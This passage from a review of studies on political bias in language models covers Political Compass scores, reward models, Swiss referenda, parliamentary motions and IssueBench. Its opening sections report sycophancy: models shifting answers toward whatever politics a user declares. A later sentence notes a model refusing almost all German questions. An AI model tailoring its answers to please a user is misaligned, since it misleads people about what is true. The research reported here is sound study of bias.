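The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. On the PCT, five of the six models moved to the right of the midpoint for the conservative asker, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the sentence might work partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Still, *Framing the Narrative* also found that a user's stated ideology shifted answers more than any other biographical detail in every model it analysed. A default score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer someone who has declared a political side.

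Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default left lean is itself partly sycophancy, which they also call accommodation. On this account, the model responds to an unidentified asker as if that person wanted left-wing answers, so telling it that the asker is progressive changes its answers little.

The imbalance could have another explanation. A left-leaning model that moved towards anyone who disagreed with it would also change little for a progressive and a lot for a conservative. The scale also limits leftward shifts, since a model already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can rise by at most 25 percentage points but can fall by 75. Törnberg and Schimmel put the rightward shift at 8.0 times the leftward one on their distance measure. That ratio is not meaningful, because the leftward shift was zero when they averaged four runs, but the imbalance itself is solid.

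They also report that models with a stronger default lean moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80, and treat this as a sign of accommodation. Some correlation would appear anyway, because the default answers enter both quantities. Call a model's default score D and its score with the conservative asker C, so that the shift is D − C. If D and C were unrelated but equally spread across models, then

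correlation of D with (D − C) = 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71

The shares in the table vary more when the asker is conservative than by default. That would lower this figure, so the overlap may explain only part of the 0.80. But with six models, a conventional 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about zero to 0.98. Törnberg and Schimmel say that a ceiling predicts the correlation, and a ceiling could exist whether or not the default lean came from accommodation.

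More direct evidence comes from prompting the models to pick the answer the asker wants. On the 30 most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unidentified asker, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. In a separate test, 94% of their descriptions of the asker named a researcher, pollster or similar figure, yet they rated this person's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. The 75% might reflect the models' own lean, if they attribute to a neutral researcher whichever answer they treat as correct.

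Presenting the asker as someone without a party, either a retiree or an ordinary American filling in a survey, moved answers away from the Democratic ones by only about 0.03 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative asker on the same questions. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, these askers should have changed the answers more. The test is not decisive, since the prompts still looked like a survey. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt. They recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting how far the score moves.

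Their study weakens another explanation for the left lean, that models tend to agree with the statements they are given. By their count, agreeing is the right-wing answer on 36 PCT statements and the left-wing answer on 20, so a tendency to agree cannot produce the overall left lean on this test.

### Stable differences between models

The main reply to these criticisms is that the lean keeps its direction when the wording and the questionnaire change. Rozado (2024) gave several political tests to 24 models, with an opening drawn at random from 18 versions and an ending from 28, and most chat models still answered left of centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave three tests to 26 models and found 25 of them in the left-libertarian quarter of the PCT. The models' economic scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 across the tests. The PCT's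 social score was harder to interpret, because it correlated at 0.72 with cultural progressivism on another test but at only 0.03 with that test's measure of attitudes to authority.

Sakhawat and colleagues also gave Röttger's ten wordings to seven further models and calculated how much of the variance (the spread in scores) came from the model and how much from the wording. On the PCT's economic axis, differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variance and wording for 0.5%. On the social axis, the figures were 94.8% and 0.6%. On every axis they report from the three tests, models accounted for more than 90% and wording for less than 2%.

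These percentages are compatible with three-point shifts, as two invented models show.

| Invented model | Score with wording 1 | Score with wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | −4 | −5.5 |
| B | +5 | +2 | +3.5 |
| Average | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each model's score moves three points when the wording changes. The scores move in opposite directions, so the average is the same for each wording, and the calculation attributes none of the variance to wording. It attributes 90% to the model, because the models' scores are far apart, and puts the other 10% in a remainder for effects that differ from model to model.

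Similarly, in Röttger's experiment, "How do you perceive" produced the more left-wing of Mistral's two scores in the table but the less left-wing of GPT-3.5's. In the Sakhawat study, the remainder is about 2.6% of the variance on the economic axis and 4.6% on the social axis, several times the share assigned to wording. Each model answered each wording once, so this remainder combines random variation with any wording effects specific to one model.

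The choice of models and the prompt also made a high figure for model identity more likely. One of the seven models scored on the libertarian right, which widened the spread between models. The ten wordings differed in only one line of a fixed template that described the task as a standardized survey for academic research, so the study did not vary who appeared to be asking.

A large share for model identity means that changes in wording rarely hide the difference between models whose scores are far apart. Most models have scores that are close together, and the differences between them are less certain. Of the 26 models in the main Sakhawat sample, 17 have economic scores between −2.7 and −5.0. That span of 2.3 points is smaller than the 2.4 points by which Mistral's score moved when one question was reworded, so a ranking within this group could depend on the prompt, even though every model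 in it leans left.

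## Deciding what a left-leaning score shows

A model could lean left under many different prompts because its answers are accurate, if the evidence on some statements favours the answer scored as left-wing. This can explain only as much of the score as comes from statements that evidence can settle.

### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

"Sex outside marriage is usually immoral", from the PCT, is a value judgement, so no data could show that agreeing or disagreeing is correct. "The rich are too highly taxed" mixes fact and value. Tax records show what the rich pay, and economists can estimate the effects of a higher rate, but "too highly" depends on a view of fairness. The claim that human activity is warming the climate, which is not in the PCT, is factual, and a model that affirms it is correct.

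Purely factual statements, such as the one on astrology, can't account for much of a PCT score. By Debevc and colleagues' weights, firmly rejecting an average social statement moves the score about a quarter of a point from where a middle answer would put it. Five factual statements of that weight would explain little more than one point of GPT-5.2's −6.09 on the social axis. Facts could affect the score more through economic statements that mix fact and values, where each answer also carries more weight.

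Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for accuracy produces a left lean. They trained reward models, which score answers and which developers use to steer a chatbot during tuning, to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and trained separately on each of four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other models. They removed the political content they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

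They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. A much simpler model that learns only short word sequences showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so writing style may be the cause for that dataset. The simple model did not reproduce the pattern on the other three datasets.

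The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues' regression has a baseline lean of −0.050 and an adjustment for each topic. Each figure below is the sum of the two, and a negative number means that the left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Lean of the truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.101 |
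| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

Climate change has the sixth-largest lean of the 15 topics in the regression, behind unions and LGBTQ+ rights, where much of the disagreement is about values. If the lean came from getting disputed facts right, climate change should be near the top. Ordinary reward models, trained on human preferences, also leaned left, most strongly on climate change.

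The study shows that a model can come to favour left-leaning statements without being tuned on political material, but it doesn't show that those statements are truer. The association may come from the text Pythia was first trained on, and Fulay and colleagues leave open whether other training goals would produce more or less of it. Accuracy can't justify the lean on value judgements. A model that regularly takes one side on them leans politically in the ordinary sense, even if nobody intended it to.

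### Base and tuned models on an academic survey

Faulborn and colleagues compared the PCT with the World Values Survey by giving the PCT's statements and 27 items from the survey to 11 models. They used 30 versions of the prompt and ran each version three times. Most of the 88,110 responses were free text, which a second program classified.

On both instruments, the base models averaged close to zero and most of the tuned models leaned left. No model was clearly on the right. The most left-leaning models were about halfway between the centre and the extreme, and GPT-4 was near the centre. The two instruments ranked the models similarly. The reported rank correlations imply that, of the 55 pairs of models, about 47 were in the same order on both instruments for economic issues and about 44 for cultural ones. The PCT can therefore show which way a model leans, but it can misplace a model relative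 to others with similar scores.

The difference between base and tuned models suggests that much of the lean arises during tuning, and the left lean of ordinary reward models is consistent with this. But an average near zero can hide large swings between prompts. One Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing when prompted for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted to "please respond". Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of all responses because the classifier was not confident enough about them.

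### Swiss referenda and parliamentary motions

Survey items and PCT statements are mostly general, and models might answer differently when asked about a specific proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland by comparing models' answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters to candidates, with their answers on proposals from federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. For each model, Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and correlated each party's position with the model's agreement with that party. A negative correlation means that the model tends to agree less with parties further to the right.

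| | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 67 policy questions, with arguments for and against | 48 proposals, with a short official summary |
| Answer | Four options, from "yes" to "no" | "Yes" or "no" |
| Compared with | Answers of 184 members of parliament | Parties' voting recommendations |
| Mean correlation, eight models | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |

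On the referenda, most models agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte, and agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on Smartvote. The correlation rose in all eight models, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The referendum pattern itself is less certain because eight models is a small sample, each correlation is based on only six parties, and none of the positive correlations is significant on its own. A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was excluded because it refused 98% of the German questions.

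One explanation is a bias toward the status quo. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that usually votes no will match them less often, whatever the proposals are about. This explanation fits those two models better than the other six, whose share of yes votes was not significantly different from 50%.

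The change of answer scale complicates the comparison. Reducing four options to two can reverse the direction of agreement, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower the level. The Smartvote measure penalises squared distances on a scale where "yes" is 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0. Suppose a model answers 75 to two questions, party A answers 25 to both, and party B answers 75 and 0. The model's agreement is 75 with A and about 72 with B. If the answers are reduced to yes and no, the model agrees with A on neither question and with B on one, so it is now closer to B. Barmettler accepts that the study can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour.

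Memory may also affect the scores. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of the referenda, and its training data may have included some of the results. Barmettler says that remembering results would not determine which party a model matches. But it would increase a model's agreement with whichever parties were usually on the winning side, and if those were the centrist ones, memory alone could make a model look centrist. Models did not match the outcome significantly less often on votes held after their release, but two of the models checked had only eight such votes each, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

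A larger study of real proposals still found a left lean. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and small open models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the populist and far right. Rewording the instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions changed some votes but not the overall pattern.

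The Dutch and Norwegian prompts also allowed only two answers, "for" and "against", so the lean can persist even when models are asked about specific proposals and given a two-way choice. The two studies may disagree because Barmettler used much newer and larger models, or because a motion's demand reads differently from a referendum summary. Response habits could also matter here, in the opposite direction. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones, a model that answers "for" too readily will resemble the left-wing parties.

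In the parliamentary study, several models supported the same motion less often when Chen and colleagues named a right-wing party as its sponsor. GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. The motion's text had not changed, so neither its factual basis nor a preference for the status quo explains the drop.

### Requests that people actually make

Many people ask chatbots to write something, and Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a test, *IssueBench*, from such requests. They collected 1.77 million opening prompts from real conversations with chatbots and filtered them for political writing tasks. From these they drew 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", with a gap for the issue. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every template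 gives about 2.49 million prompts.

The researchers gave eight models a subset of 636,000 prompts, and another model rated each reply on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against. The neutral prompts did not require a clear stance, unlike those in the open-ended experiment on Political Compass Test statements. A model was counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its replies fell into the same category, and every model had one on at least 70% of issues.

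That figure overstates how often the models took sides, because it counts "neutral" as a stance. GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 issues, but on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, that stance was neutral. It leaned for or against on the other 111, which is 52% of all the issues tested. On some of these, such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, almost nobody wants balance. Others are contested, such as gender-inclusive language, which it usually wrote about favourably.

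For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on iSideWith, a political website. On 17 of these issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, on a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). The voters were self-selected, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

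The models also went beyond the voters of both parties on ten issues, but this is only limited evidence that their views are extreme. The scale measures the share of replies on each side, not how strongly each reply favours that side. A model that wrote mildly favourable texts every time would score +1. Its answers would be more uniform than those of a divided electorate, but no stronger.

Röttger and colleagues do not settle what causes the lean. They suggest, for example, that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, without aiming at a Democratic position. Even if the lean arose that way, the models' texts would still favour one side.

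### When a neutral prompt is not neutral

The templates may have added to the lean. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real ones as examples. Human judges found the generated prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts less so. Chalkidis then gave both kinds to GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 and had three other models rate the replies from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. The prompts covered six topics and included writing tasks and requests for information or opinions.

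With neutral framings, GPT-5.4 mini's average reply was much further from neutral for templated prompts (0.48 points) than for generated ones (0.07).

| Neutral request to GPT-5.4 mini | Templated | Generated | Direction of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, information | 1.63 | 0.39 | urgent action |
| Climate change, writing | 1.56 | 0.06 | urgent action |
| Russia and Ukraine, writing | 1.36 | 0.02 | Ukraine |
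| Immigration, writing | 0.46 | 0.00 | more open immigration |

Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the total difference between the two methods. On the other four topics, the methods differ by only about 0.1 points on average. Chalkidis traces the problem to the phrases inserted into the template. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that a response is needed, and a phrase about the "Russian invasion" invites criticism of Russia. Support for Ukraine is also a poor marker of left and right, so not all of the excess is a left lean.

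This is a serious warning about neutral wording, but it doesn't measure the error in IssueBench. Chalkidis borrowed 50 of IssueBench's writing templates but wrote his own phrases to fill the gaps, and he tested two models that IssueBench did not. An average of zero can also come from balanced replies, replies that take no position, or one-sided replies that cancel out.

### Left, right or both sides

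Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, found much stronger leans in a test that the Washington Post published in June. He asked six models political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked by hand whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. He asked each question five times, and the results stayed fairly stable.

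The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would mean that Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

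OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more space for context. The word limit may well have discouraged balance, but Gemini still gave both sides in 30 words. Chalkidis tested the same version of Grok with realistic neutral prompts and unrestricted replies, and found a pattern similar to GPT-5.4 mini's, which was close to neutral. The topics also differed, so length may not fully explain the change, but a model that looks one-sided in a short answer may give both sides in a long one.

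Schaul took the questions from a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who had the public score the answers. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models in pairs, making 180,126 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that this held for 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, which matches the Post's result a year later. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

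Public ratings avoid relying on one reporter's judgement, but they measure perceived slant. Readers can see an accurate answer as slanted if it contradicts their party's position. That is less of a problem here because most of the topics involve trade-offs between values. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Westwood and his colleagues claim only that the models look left-slanted to users by default, whatever the reasons.

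The Post's scoring counts an answer as balanced if it presents both sides. It doesn't measure how much space or support each side gets, so one sentence of mild objection can change an answer's score from left-leaning to balanced. It also doesn't account for whether both sides deserve a hearing. For example, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources, and the scoring counts that as balance. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

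Hall told the Post that most political questions, unlike one about the speed of light, require people to add their values to the facts. Giving both sides is a reasonable standard for those questions, though the article also reports that many scholars consider a middle position itself political. Giving both sides is the wrong standard for a factual question, because an answer that wrongly gave equal weight to the claim that humans are not warming the climate would count as balanced under the Post's scoring.
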